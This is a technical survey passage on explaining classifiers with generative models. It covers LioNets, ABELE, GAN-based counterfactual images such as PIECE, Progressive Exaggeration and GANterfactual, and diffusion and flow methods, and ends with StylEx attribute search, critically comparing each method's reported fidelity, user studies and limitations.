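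The paper also reports that LioNets' neighbours are closer to the original than LIME's in the penultimate layer, with average distances of 0.22 and 0.94 in the hate-speech example. In the input space, LIME's neighbours were closer, at 0.40 compared with 0.76 for LioNets. Each method produces closer neighbours in the space where it makes its changes, so these distances don't show which neighbourhood gives the better explanation.

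One advantage of decoded neighbours is that they can contain words missing from the original. In a second paper, *LioNets*, Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2021) describe a comment about "religions" in which several words were outside the network's vocabulary. The network gave it a 46 per cent probability of being hate speech. LioNets also gave weights to words that appeared only in the neighbours. Replacing an unknown word with one of these, "muslims", raised the probability to 62 per cent.

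### When a close fit does not give a truer explanation

*Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs on the neighbours. In the 2021 paper, Mollas and colleagues measured it as an average absolute error on four tasks. Two were detecting spam and hate speech, and the other two used simulated sensor readings from jet engines to predict whether an engine needed maintenance and how long it would last. They generated neighbours by adding random noise to the activation, keeping each entry within the range seen in training.

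They also checked the explanations against the network itself. If a word or sensor has a positive weight, raising its value should raise the network's output. A weight that fails such a check is untruthful. The table gives both measures on validation data. It includes Gradient×Input, which uses no surrogate and multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output with respect to that input.

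| Task | Surrogate error, LIME | Surrogate error, LioNets | Untruthful weights, LIME | Untruthful weights, LioNets | Untruthful weights, Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.0130 | 0.00006 | 21.6% | 19.5% | 3.0% |
| Hate speech | 0.0260 | 0.0021 | 46.3% | 48.5% | not run |
| Engine maintenance | 0.0651 | 0.0014 | 36.0% | 34.6% | 26.0% |
| Engine lifetime | 0.0488 | 0.0162 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 24.3% |

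LioNets' surrogate has an error between 3 and 200 times lower than LIME's, but its weights are no more truthful. On average across all tasks and both training and validation data, 35.99 per cent of LioNets' weights were untruthful, compared with 35.67 per cent of LIME's. Gradient×Input did better than both wherever it could be run.

A likely reason is that each surrogate has its own neighbours. Suppose the network gives all of LioNets' neighbours a spam probability between 0.100 and 0.104. A surrogate that outputs 0.102 whatever the text is off by at most 0.002, but it explains nothing. If the probabilities for LIME's neighbours range from 0.02 to 0.60, a surrogate that identifies the important words could easily have a larger error. Dividing the error by the spread of the network's outputs would make the comparison fairer.

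Changing the real input is a more direct check. The network predicted a 56 per cent probability that one engine needed maintenance, and LioNets highlighted the recent readings of one sensor. Lowering the last ten readings by 0.1 cut the probability to 35 per cent, so the prediction did depend on them. After a similar change in the lifetime task, Mollas and colleagues write that they extended the component's life, but they only changed its predicted lifetime.

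### ABELE

A changed code may decode to nonsense, because an ordinary autoencoder learns to decode only the codes that its training images produce, and there may be large gaps between them. *Adversarial autoencoders* (Makhzani et al., 2015) reduce this problem by applying a GAN's discriminator to the codes instead of the images. The discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from random draws from a chosen distribution, such as a Gaussian, while the encoder acts as the generator and learns to produce codes that the discriminator can't distinguish from those draws.

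Each training step first updates the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error. It then updates the discriminator to tell the encoder's codes apart from random draws from the chosen distribution, and updates the encoder to make them harder to tell apart. The codes come to fill that distribution, so a random draw from it should decode to a plausible image. On handwritten digits, Makhzani and colleagues found no visible gaps among the codes, while a variational autoencoder, which uses a mathematical penalty instead of a discriminator, left some regions empty.

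*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) describes ABELE (Adversarial Black box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars), which uses such an autoencoder to encode the picture as 4, 8 or 16 numbers, depending on the dataset. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters codes and keeps the most suitable, generates neighbours, some with the same label as the original and some with a different one. ABELE discards codes that the discriminator rates below 0.5, decodes the rest and uses the classifier to label the decoded images. It then trains a decision tree to predict these labels from the codes.

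The path the original picture takes through the tree is a rule. With invented numbers, it might be "if $z_1 > 0.3$ and $z_3 < 1.2$, the label is nine". A counterfactual rule is a path to a different label that breaks as few of these conditions as possible, such as "if $z_1 \le 0.3$ and $z_3 < 1.2$, the label is four".

Nobody can tell what $z_1$ means, so ABELE draws random codes that satisfy each rule and decodes them. Images from the original rule are *exemplars*, and those from counterfactual rules are *counter-exemplars*. For one handwritten nine, the exemplars included shapes very close to a four but with a closed loop. One counter-exemplar had a gap at the top of the loop, and the classifier labelled it a four. ABELE finds such images by sampling, whereas the GANs in the next section learn to produce them directly. In the procedure Guidotti and colleagues describe, ABELE checks these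 samples against the rule and the discriminator's rating but does not query the classifier again. An exemplar could therefore have the wrong label where the tree is wrong, so it is worth running each one through the classifier.

ABELE also computes a saliency map, which gives the median difference between the original and the exemplars at each pixel. A value near zero is meant to show that the pixel must stay as it is to keep the label, and a large value is meant to show that it may vary. But values near zero can be misleading. The corners of a digit picture are black in nearly every exemplar, so the map marks them as essential even if the classifier ignores them. A pixel that is lighter in half the exemplars and darker in the other half can also have a median near zero.

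### Results on three datasets

Guidotti and colleagues tested ABELE on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. On each dataset, they explained predictions by a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Fidelity is the share of neighbours that the surrogate and the classifier label alike. ABELE's fidelity was higher than LIME's for the random forests on all three datasets, but slightly lower for the neural networks. The researchers nevertheless claim in their abstract that ABELE outperforms existing explainers on fidelity. ABELE's scores varied much less from picture to picture than LIME's.

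To measure *relevance*, the researchers covered the pixels with the lowest saliency values and counted how many pictures kept their label. ABELE did best on CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets it was among the best with grey or white masks, but it did poorly on MNIST with black masks. Masked pictures are as unnatural as LIME's neighbours, so these scores partly reflect how blocks of colour affect the classifiers.

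*Coherence* and *stability* measure how much the saliency map $s$ changes when the picture changes a little:

$$\max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert s(x') - s(x) \rVert}{\lVert x' - x \rVert}$$

For coherence, $x'$ is another real picture with the same label, while for stability it is a copy of the original picture with random noise added. Lower values are better. The table shows coherence, including that of a plain gradient map, which marks the pixels to which the network's output is most sensitive.

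| Dataset | Neural network, ABELE | Neural network, LIME | Neural network, gradient map | Random forest, ABELE | Random forest, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.380 | 1.475 | 0.391 | 0.568 | 2.593 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.451 | 1.618 | 0.413 | 0.821 | 2.534 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.575 | 1.919 | 0.471 | 0.794 | 1.692 |

For the neural networks, ABELE's stability scores are far better than LIME's but almost identical to the gradient map's, with a marginal advantage only on MNIST. A stable explanation also isn't necessarily faithful, since an explainer that returned the same map for every picture would score a perfect 0. Guidotti and colleagues credit ABELE's stability to the autoencoder, a type of network also used to remove noise from images. If it removes the noise before ABELE generates neighbours, the explanation will stay the same even where the noise affects the classifier.

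The researchers did not test the explanations on people. Later studies, including *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021), applied ABELE to medical images.

### What the decoder cannot produce

The surrogate learns only from inputs that the decoder can produce, and its fidelity is usually measured only on those inputs. A decoder trained on the water-bird photographs will produce ducks on lakes and sparrows among trees, but rarely a duck in a forest. A decision tree that separates the neighbours by beak shape could therefore reach 100 per cent fidelity even if the classifier relies on the background.

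LIME might do better here because it can grey out the lake and leave the duck, which no realistic decoder would do. Such unnatural neighbours can separate features that always occur together in the data and that realistic neighbours tend to keep together, but the classifier's predictions on unnatural inputs are harder to interpret.

A decoder can also lose details of the input it is meant to vary. In the 2021 LioNets paper, the decoder for text messages had an average error of 0.0024 on test data, yet it rebuilt one 13-word message without "each", "even", "never" and "reason", and added "for", "it" and "the". The average error is low despite such mistakes because each message is a list of 1,000 numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, and nearly all of them are zero. If the network's prediction depended on "never" and no neighbour contained the word, the surrogate could not learn its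 weight. ABELE's autoencoder for CIFAR-10 had a reconstruction error of 20.3 on its training pictures and 45.1 on others, so its neighbours may be poor for the new pictures that someone wants explained.

Recent work replaces these small decoders with more capable generators. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent variants of a text instead of deleting words, and *Inpainting Insights* (2026) fills in parts of a picture photorealistically instead of masking them. These generators can produce a wider range of neighbours, but a generator that strongly favours familiar combinations will still rarely produce an image of the duck in the forest.

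A researcher can check for these failures before trusting a surrogate. The simplest check is to encode and decode the original input and run the copy through the classifier. If the prediction changes much, the neighbours surround a different input from the one being explained. With LioNets, the researcher can also feed each changed activation into the network's output layer and compare the result with the prediction for the decoded input. A large gap means that the decoder did not carry out the intended change. The researcher should also test the surrogate on inputs that the decoder did not make, such as real examples close to the original and deliberate edits like the duck pasted into a forest.

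## Changing an image with a GAN until the prediction changes

ABELE finds images with a different label by drawing random codes and decoding them. A GAN allows a more direct approach, which is to look for the smallest change that gives the desired prediction. Let $C$ be the classifier, $G$ the generator and $z_0$ the latent code of the original image. The task is to find a code $z'$ that solves

$$\min_{z'} \lVert z' - z_0 \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad C(G(z')) = c'$$

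where $c'$ is the target class. The counterfactual image is $G(z')$. Some methods run this search separately for every image, while others train a generator to produce the altered image in a single pass.

### Why not change the pixels directly?

The simplest approach would be to search without a generator for the image closest to the original that the classifier assigns to another class. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) point out in *CounterFlow* that this search finds an *adversarial example*, an image that the classifier labels differently after a change too small to see.

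Many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the prediction. A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers. Suppose these numbers run from 0 to 1 and the gradient of the logit with respect to each has an average size of 0.01. The sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering a number increases the logit. Now change every number by 0.005 in the direction that increases the logit. Each change is little more than one of the 256 brightness levels on an ordinary screen, but together they raise the logit by 49,152 × 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 2.5, enough to take a probability of 0.27 to about 0.81.

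An adversarial example reveals something true about a classifier, but Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019) note in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* that an imperceptible change cannot show people what bias the classifier has. They use a GAN to rule out such changes. A generator for handwritten digits may produce a 784-pixel picture from a latent code of only 10 numbers, so it cannot produce most of the faint pixel patterns that would fool the classifier. It can make changes that a person can see, such as thickening a stroke or closing a loop.

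This does not guarantee a meaningful edit, although Liu and colleagues say it does. Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, ran a plain search in the latent space of a GAN and stopped it as soon as the prediction changed. In one example, the classifier had mistaken an 8 for a 3, and the search corrected the prediction with a change that people could not detect. A generator makes invisible changes less likely, but if the original is close to the boundary between two classes, a tiny step in latent space may still cross it.

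### A worked example

Suppose a generator of bird photographs has two latent attributes: $u$ controls the amount of water in the background and $v$ the breadth of the beak. The classifier's logit for "water bird" is

$$2u + 0.5v - 1$$

The original picture, a small bird in a wood, is at (0, 0). Its logit is −1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27. The prediction changes where the logit is 0, along the line $2u + 0.5v = 1$. The shortest way to a line is at right angles to it, so the two attributes change in proportion to their weights:

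$$(u, v) = \frac{(2,\ 0.5)}{2^2 + 0.5^2} \approx (0.47,\ 0.12)$$

At this point the probability is exactly 0.5. Going twice as far, to (0.94, 0.24), raises the logit to 1 and the probability to 0.73. As the picture changed, a pond would spread behind the bird and the beak would become very slightly broader.

Most of the change in the logit comes from the water, which adds 0.94 on the way to the boundary, while the beak adds 0.06. The beak changes only because the formula measures distance in a straight line. Adding water alone would reach the boundary at $u = 0.5$, along a path about 3 per cent longer. If distance were the sum of the two changes, adding water alone would be the shortest route. A faint change that accompanies an obvious one is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on the fainter feature.

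The example also assumes that the generator can vary the water and the beak separately. A GAN, like the decoders behind LioNets and ABELE, may be unable to do this if the two nearly always appear together in its training photographs. The viewer would then see both change, even if the classifier ignored the beak.

### Searching a ready-made GAN

Liu and colleagues search with a GAN that has already been trained. They measure the change in pixels instead of latent distance, and replace the strict condition on the prediction with a penalty:

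$$\min_{z'}\; \lambda\, \text{Loss}(C(G(z')), c') + \lVert G(z') - x \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the original image. The first term is large when the classifier gives the target class a low probability, and the second is the total change over all pixels. At each step, the generator draws the picture for the current code, the classifier scores it, and backpropagation through both frozen networks gives the gradient for adjusting the code. A high $\lambda$ favors changing the prediction even if the picture changes a lot, while a low one keeps the picture close to the original. One can find the smallest sufficient change by repeating the search with different values of $\lambda$, chosen by bisection.

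On handwritten digits, the search turned a 9 into various other digits, but the image became a 0 before it became a 2 or a 6. This detour may not reflect anything the classifier has learned about nines, since it also depends on how the GAN has arranged the digits in its latent space. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists such paths through other classes as a weakness of latent search, because the gradient can fade on a long route and leave the search stuck.

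Liu and colleagues also studied a classifier that labels celebrity portraits as young or old, with an accuracy of about 91 per cent. They used AttGAN, a generator that takes a photograph and a list of attributes such as hair colour, baldness and glasses. Age is one of these attributes, and the search would have changed it, so the researchers kept it fixed and let the other 12 vary. In all three portraits of young women that they show, the search added glasses to change the prediction to "old". Glasses were much more common among the people labelled old in the training data.

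This is fairly good evidence of a bias because AttGAN treats glasses as a separate attribute. However, the search changed several attributes at once, and three portraits are a small sample. Adding only glasses to a few hundred young faces and counting how many predictions change would give stronger evidence.

### PIECE

AttGAN takes a photograph as input, but an ordinary GAN starts from random numbers and has no encoder. Before one can edit a particular picture, one has to find a code that reproduces it. Kenny and Keane do this by gradient descent from a random starting point:

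$$z_0 = \arg\min_{z}\; \lVert h(G(z)) - h(x) \rVert^2 + \lVert G(z) - x \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the activation of the classifier's penultimate layer. The second term makes the generated picture look like the original, and the first makes the classifier represent it in the same way. As with a decoded copy, one should check that the classifier gives $G(z_0)$ much the same prediction as $x$ before going on.

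Their method, PIECE (short for "PlausIble Exceptionality-based Contrastive Explanations"), finds whatever in the picture is unusual for the target class and makes it normal, rather than looking for the smallest change. The idea comes from psychology. When people hear that a man died in a car crash after taking an unusual route home, they tend to say that he would have lived if he had taken his normal route.

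If the classifier has made a mistake, the target is the correct class. Otherwise PIECE pushes the code away from the current prediction and takes the first new class it reaches. It then proceeds in three steps:

1. For each neuron in the penultimate layer, PIECE estimates how the neuron behaves on training pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class. It records how often the neuron is active and how its values are distributed when it is. A value with a probability below 5 per cent counts as exceptional.
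2. PIECE replaces exceptional values with the value expected for the target class, but only where this moves the prediction towards that class.
3. A second search finds a code whose picture produces the corrected activation $h'$, by minimising $\lVert h(G(z)) - h' \rVert^2$.

For example, a neuron might be active for 98 per cent of the pictures that the classifier labels 8, but inactive for the misread 8. This inactivity is exceptional because it has a probability of only 2 per cent. If the neuron counts in favour of "8", PIECE activates it at its usual strength. In one of Kenny and Keane's pictures, the corrections turned the misread digit into a clear 8 with a cursive stroke. The statistics come from the classifier's predictions rather than the correct labels, so they describe what the classifier has learned, including its errors.

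Kenny and Keane compared PIECE with the plain search that stops at the boundary. They measured the average probability of the prediction over 1,000 runs with random neurons switched off. The average was 0.99 for PIECE and 0.52 for the plain search on 163 handwritten digits, and 0.96 and 0.61 on 60 colour photographs. They conclude that PIECE's images are more plausible, but the test favours PIECE. The plain search will score near 0.5 by design because it stops at the boundary, and PIECE will produce typical images because it sets features to typical values.

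Cao and colleagues object to stopping a counterfactual just past the classifier's boundary, because an image that the classifier calls a 6 can mislead if it lacks the features of a real 6. They want to keep changing the image until it would also count as a real 6. This makes sense for improving a classifier or learning about the digits. But for someone who wants to know what the classifier does, a false 6 that it accepts is an important discovery, and continuing to a perfect 6 would hide it. Going further also adds changes that were not needed to change the prediction. A sensible compromise is to show one image at the boundary and one well beyond it.

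PIECE can also stop just before the prediction changes, which produces a *semi-factual*, an explanation of the form "even if". In one example, a 9 with its loop wide open looks much like a 4, but the classifier still labels it 9. Such pictures show how much a feature can vary without changing the prediction. Kenny and Keane found that PIECE could change the pixels further than the plain search could before the prediction changed.

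### A generator that takes the desired prediction as input

A latent search has to be repeated for every image. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack et al., 2019) instead trains an encoder and a generator for a particular classifier, so a new image needs only one pass. *Explaining in Style* (2021), covered in the next section, also includes the classifier in the GAN's training.

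The generator receives the code of the original picture and the prediction the new picture should produce. Singla and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and give the generator the number of the bin that contains the desired prediction. With ten bins, a face that the classifier rates as smiling with a probability of 0.25 is in the third bin. Asking for the fourth bin, then the fifth and so on, gives a series of pictures in which the smile gradually grows.

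Let $x_\delta$ be the picture intended to change the probability $f(x)$ by $\delta$, and let $b$ be the bin of the original prediction. Slightly simplified, the encoder $E$ and the generator minimise

$$L_{\text{GAN}} + D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(f(x)+\delta \,\|\, f(x_\delta)\bigr) + 100\,\bigl(\lVert x - G(E(x), b)\rVert_1 + \lVert x - G(E(x_\delta), b)\rVert_1\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual GAN loss, except that the discriminator also takes the bin as input. It estimates whether a picture looks like a real one with that prediction.

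The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the requested probability and the one the classifier gives. It is 0 when the two agree. If the requested probability is 0.9 and the classifier gives 0.6, the term is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

The last term preserves the rest of the picture. Its first part requires the generator to return the original when no change is requested. The second part requires it to recover the original from the altered picture, which is hard if the alteration has removed the person's features.

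Singla and colleagues tested the effect of each loss using a classifier that labels faces as young or old. They used a face recognition network to check whether the altered picture still showed the same person. With the weights above, 72 per cent of the pictures passed this check. Without the reconstruction term, none passed. Without the GAN loss, 99.8 per cent passed, but the images were less realistic. Raising the weight of the GAN loss from 1 to 100 gave the best realism score of these settings, but only 18 per cent of the pictures passed. A realistic picture may therefore show a different person, and the viewer then can't tell which of the many differences changed the prediction.

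Singla and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier that detects an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. A separate network outlined the heart in each original X-ray, and the researchers transferred the outline to the generated version by aligning the two images. The heart grew as the requested probability increased, which they take as agreement with the definition of the disease. However, the generator could learn to enlarge the heart even if the classifier did not use it. The discriminator compares each generated image with real ones that have the same prediction, so training rewards the generator for drawing any feature common among them. If the classifier relied on pacemakers, and patients with pacemakers often had large hearts, the generator could learn to draw both.

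A more informative test used a classifier with a known bias. The researchers trained it to recognise smiles on a set in which all the smiling faces were male, and trained another on a balanced set. When they used the GAN to produce a face that was not smiling, the gender also changed in 35 per cent of the pictures for the biased classifier and 8 per cent for the balanced one. When they used it to produce a smiling face, the figures were 12 and 7 per cent.

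People found the bias hard to see. Online workers looked at series of pictures with a growing smile and chose whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing. For the biased classifier, they chose "smile and gender" in only 12.5 per cent of cases, partly because gender did not change in most of the pictures. Singla and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.75 per cent for this "bias detection" task, but they counted "smile" as the correct answer for both classifiers.

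### Translating one class into another

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, treat a counterfactual as a translation from one class of images to another. They start from CycleGAN, which consists of two GANs. For chest X-rays, the generator $G$ turns healthy lungs into lungs with pneumonia, and the generator $F$ does the reverse. Each has a discriminator that compares its products with real X-rays of the target class. No pairs of X-rays from the same patient are necessary, because a *cycle-consistency* loss requires that a round trip return the original:

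$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_y \lVert G(F(y)) - y \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is an X-ray of a healthy patient and $y$ is an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia. If $G$ moved the ribs or changed the patient's build, it would be hard for $F$ to undo the change.

A plain CycleGAN learns the difference between two sets of X-rays, and the classifier plays no part in this. Its images would explain the classifier only if the classifier were perfect and used every feature that distinguishes the sets. Mertes and colleagues therefore add a loss that runs the translated images through the frozen classifier:

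$$L_{\text{counter}} = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert C(G(x)) - (0,1) \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_y \lVert C(F(y)) - (1,0) \rVert^2$$

The classifier outputs a pair of probabilities, first for healthy lungs and then for pneumonia. If it gives a healthy X-ray translated to pneumonia a pneumonia probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. At a probability of 0.95, the loss is 0.005. Another loss penalizes each generator for changing an image that already belongs to the target class. The cycle loss has 10 times the weight of the GAN losses, and the other two losses have the same weight as the GAN losses.

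The classifier was a version of AlexNet with an accuracy of 91.7 per cent. On 2,972 test images, GANterfactual changed the classifier's prediction in 94.7 per cent of cases, compared with 37.8 per cent for a plain CycleGAN. GANterfactual's success rate was 99.8 per cent when adding signs of pneumonia and 87.2 per cent when removing them.

The gap shows that a plain translation between classes can be a poor explanation, but it does not prove that the new images are faithful. The added loss rewards the generators for any change that alters the classifier's output, including faint patterns like those in adversarial examples. The discriminators make such changes less likely but not impossible.

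The targets (0,1) and (1,0) also require complete certainty, so the images overstate the signs of disease. Mertes and colleagues chose this for people without medical training. For experts, they suggest targets close to the decision boundary, such as (0.49, 0.51), although they did not test this thoroughly.

CounteRGAN, by Nemirovsky and colleagues, uses a generator that produces only the change to add to the input. This is also convenient for tabular data. For a rejected loan application, the generator might output "income +2,000, debt −500", which the applicant can read without comparing the original application with the changed one.

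### Do people learn more from the altered X-rays?

Mertes and colleagues tested their images on 118 people, only eight of whom reported experience in health care. One group saw counterfactual images, another saw LIME's highlighted patches, and the third saw heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through the layers to the pixels. Everyone looked at 12 X-rays, using a slider that blended the original into the explanation, and guessed whether the classifier had predicted pneumonia. The classifier was right about six X-rays and wrong about six, so knowing the correct diagnosis was not enough to guess its prediction.

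The table shows the counterfactual group's advantage in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Advantage over LRP | Advantage over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the classifier's predictions | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what the classifier looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Confidence in one's guesses | 0.78 | 0.74 |
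| Trust in the system | 0.58 | not significant |

The effect on guessing is very large, but counterfactual images partly reveal the answer. If the slider makes the lungs cloudier, it is moving the image towards pneumonia, so the classifier must have labelled the original healthy. A participant can work this out without knowing how the classifier would label an X-ray shown without an explanation. The heatmaps contained no such hint, especially since the researchers had left out the areas that counted against the prediction, because those areas had confused people in a pilot study.

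The participants' descriptions are better evidence of understanding. After the 12 X-rays, participants wrote down what they thought the classifier based its predictions on, and two raters checked whether they mentioned the cloudiness of the lungs. The counterfactual group did so more often. Several people in the heatmap groups instead named organs or regions, such as the abdomen or the spine. This result fits the task, because pneumonia appears as a change of texture in places that a heatmap would also highlight in healthy lungs. Mertes and colleagues warn that the advantage may not carry over to tasks where an object's position matters more than its texture.

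The LIME group was much worse than the counterfactual group at predicting what the classifier would do, but it trusted the system about as much.

### Choosing between the procedures

The procedures differ mainly in when the computation happens. A latent search needs no new training if a suitable generator exists, but it requires a separate optimisation for every image, and PIECE requires at least two per image. The trained generators take much longer to set up but then explain each image in one pass.

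| | Latent search (Liu and colleagues, PIECE) | Progressive Exaggeration | GANterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A GAN trained on similar images; PIECE also needs the classifier's activations on its training data | Images and the classifier's predictions for them | Images sorted into two classes |
| Gradients of the classifier | For every explanation | During training | During training |
| Work per image | One or more searches | One pass | One pass |
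| A new classifier | Same GAN | New training | New training |
| Many classes | One GAN for all | Designed for two classes | One CycleGAN for each pair |

The last row alone can determine which method to use. GANterfactual needs 45 CycleGANs for a classifier with 10 classes and 4,950 for one with 100. A latent search is better suited to classifiers with many classes, and to comparing several classifiers on the same images. A trained generator is better for explaining one fixed classifier's predictions on thousands of images, or when users want to move a slider and see the result immediately.

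All three methods need a classifier through which gradients can pass, although papers often call them model-agnostic, meaning that they work with any classifier. To use them on a service that returns only a label, one would first have to train a differentiable copy of it, and the images would then explain the copy instead of the service.

### GANs and diffusion models

By 2026, GANs were no longer the usual choice for generating counterfactual images. According to Sevellec and colleagues, *diffusion models* dominate high-quality image generation. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and generates a new one by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. To make a counterfactual, a method called DiME adds noise to the original image and uses the classifier's gradient to steer how the noise is removed. The ACE method first makes an adversarial example, then uses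 the diffusion model to remove the invisible pattern and leave a change that people can see.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) reports that diffusion methods that don't use the classifier's gradients, such as TIME and DiffEx, score lower on the standard measures. With diffusion, it can also still be unclear whether the picture reflects only what the classifier has learned. The diffusion method DVCE uses a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, to partly guide the changes when its gradient disagrees with that of the classifier being explained. This avoids meaningless patterns, but some of what appears in the picture may come from the second classifier.

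GANs are still faster than diffusion methods. Once trained, the generators of Singla and colleagues and of Mertes and colleagues need one pass, whereas a diffusion method applies guidance at every cleaning step. DiME also runs an inner cleaning loop at each step, so the number of passes grows with the square of the number of steps. With 60 steps and an inner loop that covers all the remaining ones, DiME would need 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 passes. FastDiME replaces the inner loop with a single estimate and runs about 20 times faster in practice, but Sevellec and colleagues still describe it as much slower than one pass.

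It is harder to say how much better the images from diffusion models are, because recent papers mostly compare new methods with diffusion models and leave out the GAN methods described above. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) includes DiME and ACE among its four baselines, and *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the diffusion method L-DVCE. According to Sevellec and colleagues, earlier work also rarely reported realism, speed and success in changing the prediction together.

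A single score for each method is not enough to compare GANs with diffusion models. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), a study of detectors for faked images, explains that any method can change more predictions by editing more heavily, but the results are then further from the original images. A GAN that changes 95 per cent of predictions with heavy edits may be no better than a diffusion model that changes 85 per cent with light ones. The study therefore runs each method at several strengths and plots the effect on the classifier against the distance from the originals. A fair comparison of GANs and diffusion models would need such curves for the same classifier and the same images, along with the time each method takes per image.

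Some newer methods try to combine realism with speed through *flow matching*, which trains a network to transform one set of images smoothly into another. LeapFactual moves an image's latent code to a state without class information, then back again under the target class, and repeats this if necessary. It needs only the classifier's predictions, not its gradients, so Cao and colleagues could also use it with human annotators in place of a classifier. CounterFlow moves the original image's pixels directly towards the target class, using one network for all pairs of classes. Sevellec and colleagues report that its image quality matches or exceeds that of the best earlier methods, with far less computation than GANs and diffusion models need.

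CounterFlow learns from pairs of real images, each consisting of an image from one predicted class and the most similar one available from another. This helps the results look natural, but it also makes the network learn everything that tends to differ between the two classes. For the water-bird classifier, the closest match to a sparrow in a wood might well be a duck on a pond, and the network would learn to change the beak along with the background. An added classification loss rewards changes that affect the prediction but does not penalise other changes.

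## Finding what a classifier or a neuron responds to with a GAN

A counterfactual image explains one prediction, but anyone deciding whether to rely on a classifier needs to know what the classifier responds to across thousands of pictures. Inspecting counterfactual images one by one is slow, and the generators of Singla and colleagues and of Mertes and colleagues may alter hair, skin and glasses at once. *Explaining in Style*, by researchers at Google, describes StylEx, a method that looks for separate attributes that one can increase or decrease in any picture and selects those that change the prediction most.

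### How StylEx trains its generator

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that converts its latent code into a long list of numbers called *style coordinates*. Each coordinate scales one channel in one layer of the generator. Wu and colleagues had found that one coordinate often controls just one visible attribute.

An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns nothing about the classifier, so it may have no coordinate for the detail the classifier relies on. When the Google researchers left the classifier out of training on photographs of retinas, the generator produced only healthy retinas, so it could not show which signs of disease a classifier had learned.

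StylEx therefore adds an encoder $E$ and gives the generator $G$ both the code of the original picture $x$ and the classifier's output $C(x)$. The generator returns a copy, $x' = G(E(x), C(x))$, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

The first term is the usual GAN loss. The second comes from StyleGAN2 and encourages steps of equal size in the latent space to change the picture by similar amounts. The other two are

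$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x' - x\rVert_1 + \text{LPIPS}(x', x) + \lVert E(x') - E(x)\rVert_1$$

$$L_{\text{cls}} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\bigr)$$

LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to people by comparing the activations they produce in another trained network. The classifier loss is 0 when the classifier makes the same prediction for the copy as for the original.

In Progressive Exaggeration, the corresponding loss trains the generator to change the prediction. StylEx trains the generator to preserve the prediction, and changes it only later, during the search for attributes. As with GANterfactual, a faint pattern could satisfy this loss just as well as a visible symptom could.

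### The search for attributes

The search procedure, AttFind, starts with pictures that the classifier does not assign to a chosen class, such as portraits it does not label "old".

1. For every picture, AttFind moves each style coordinate up and then down, and records how much the logit for "old" changes.
2. It averages these changes over the pictures, and discards any coordinate that raises the average logit in both directions.
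3. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. It removes the pictures whose logit this change raised by more than a set threshold, then returns to step 2 with the rest.

The search stops when it has found the desired number of attributes or no pictures are left. With 5,000 coordinates and 200 pictures, the first step requires 2 million generated images, but later rounds can reuse the measurements.

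Removing pictures gives a more varied list, at a price. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the search starts with 100 portraits:

| Attribute | Increase in logit | Average over 100 portraits | Average after selecting glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 3 for 60 portraits, 0 for the rest | 1.8 | selected |
| Grey eyebrows | 2.5 for the same 60, 0 for the rest | 1.5 | 0 |
| Wrinkles | 2 for the other 40, 0 for the rest | 0.8 | 2 |

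AttFind selects glasses, removes 60 portraits, selects wrinkles and stops. It never selects grey eyebrows, although they strongly affect the classifier. An attribute's absence from AttFind's list therefore doesn't show that it has no effect on the classifier.

The same coordinates can explain the classifier's prediction for a single picture. One can show the attributes with the largest individual effects on the prediction, or change more and more attributes together until the prediction changes. For one leaf that the classifier labelled sick, changing each of three attributes alone had a small effect, but changing all three together changed the label.

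### What ten attributes can change

The researchers took 1,000 random pictures for each of six classifiers and changed up to ten of the selected attributes. The table shows the share of pictures whose predicted class changed. The middle column gives the results for AttFind on a generator trained without the classifier, and the last gives those for Wu and colleagues' method of selecting coordinates.

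| Classifier | StylEx | Without the classifier in training | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
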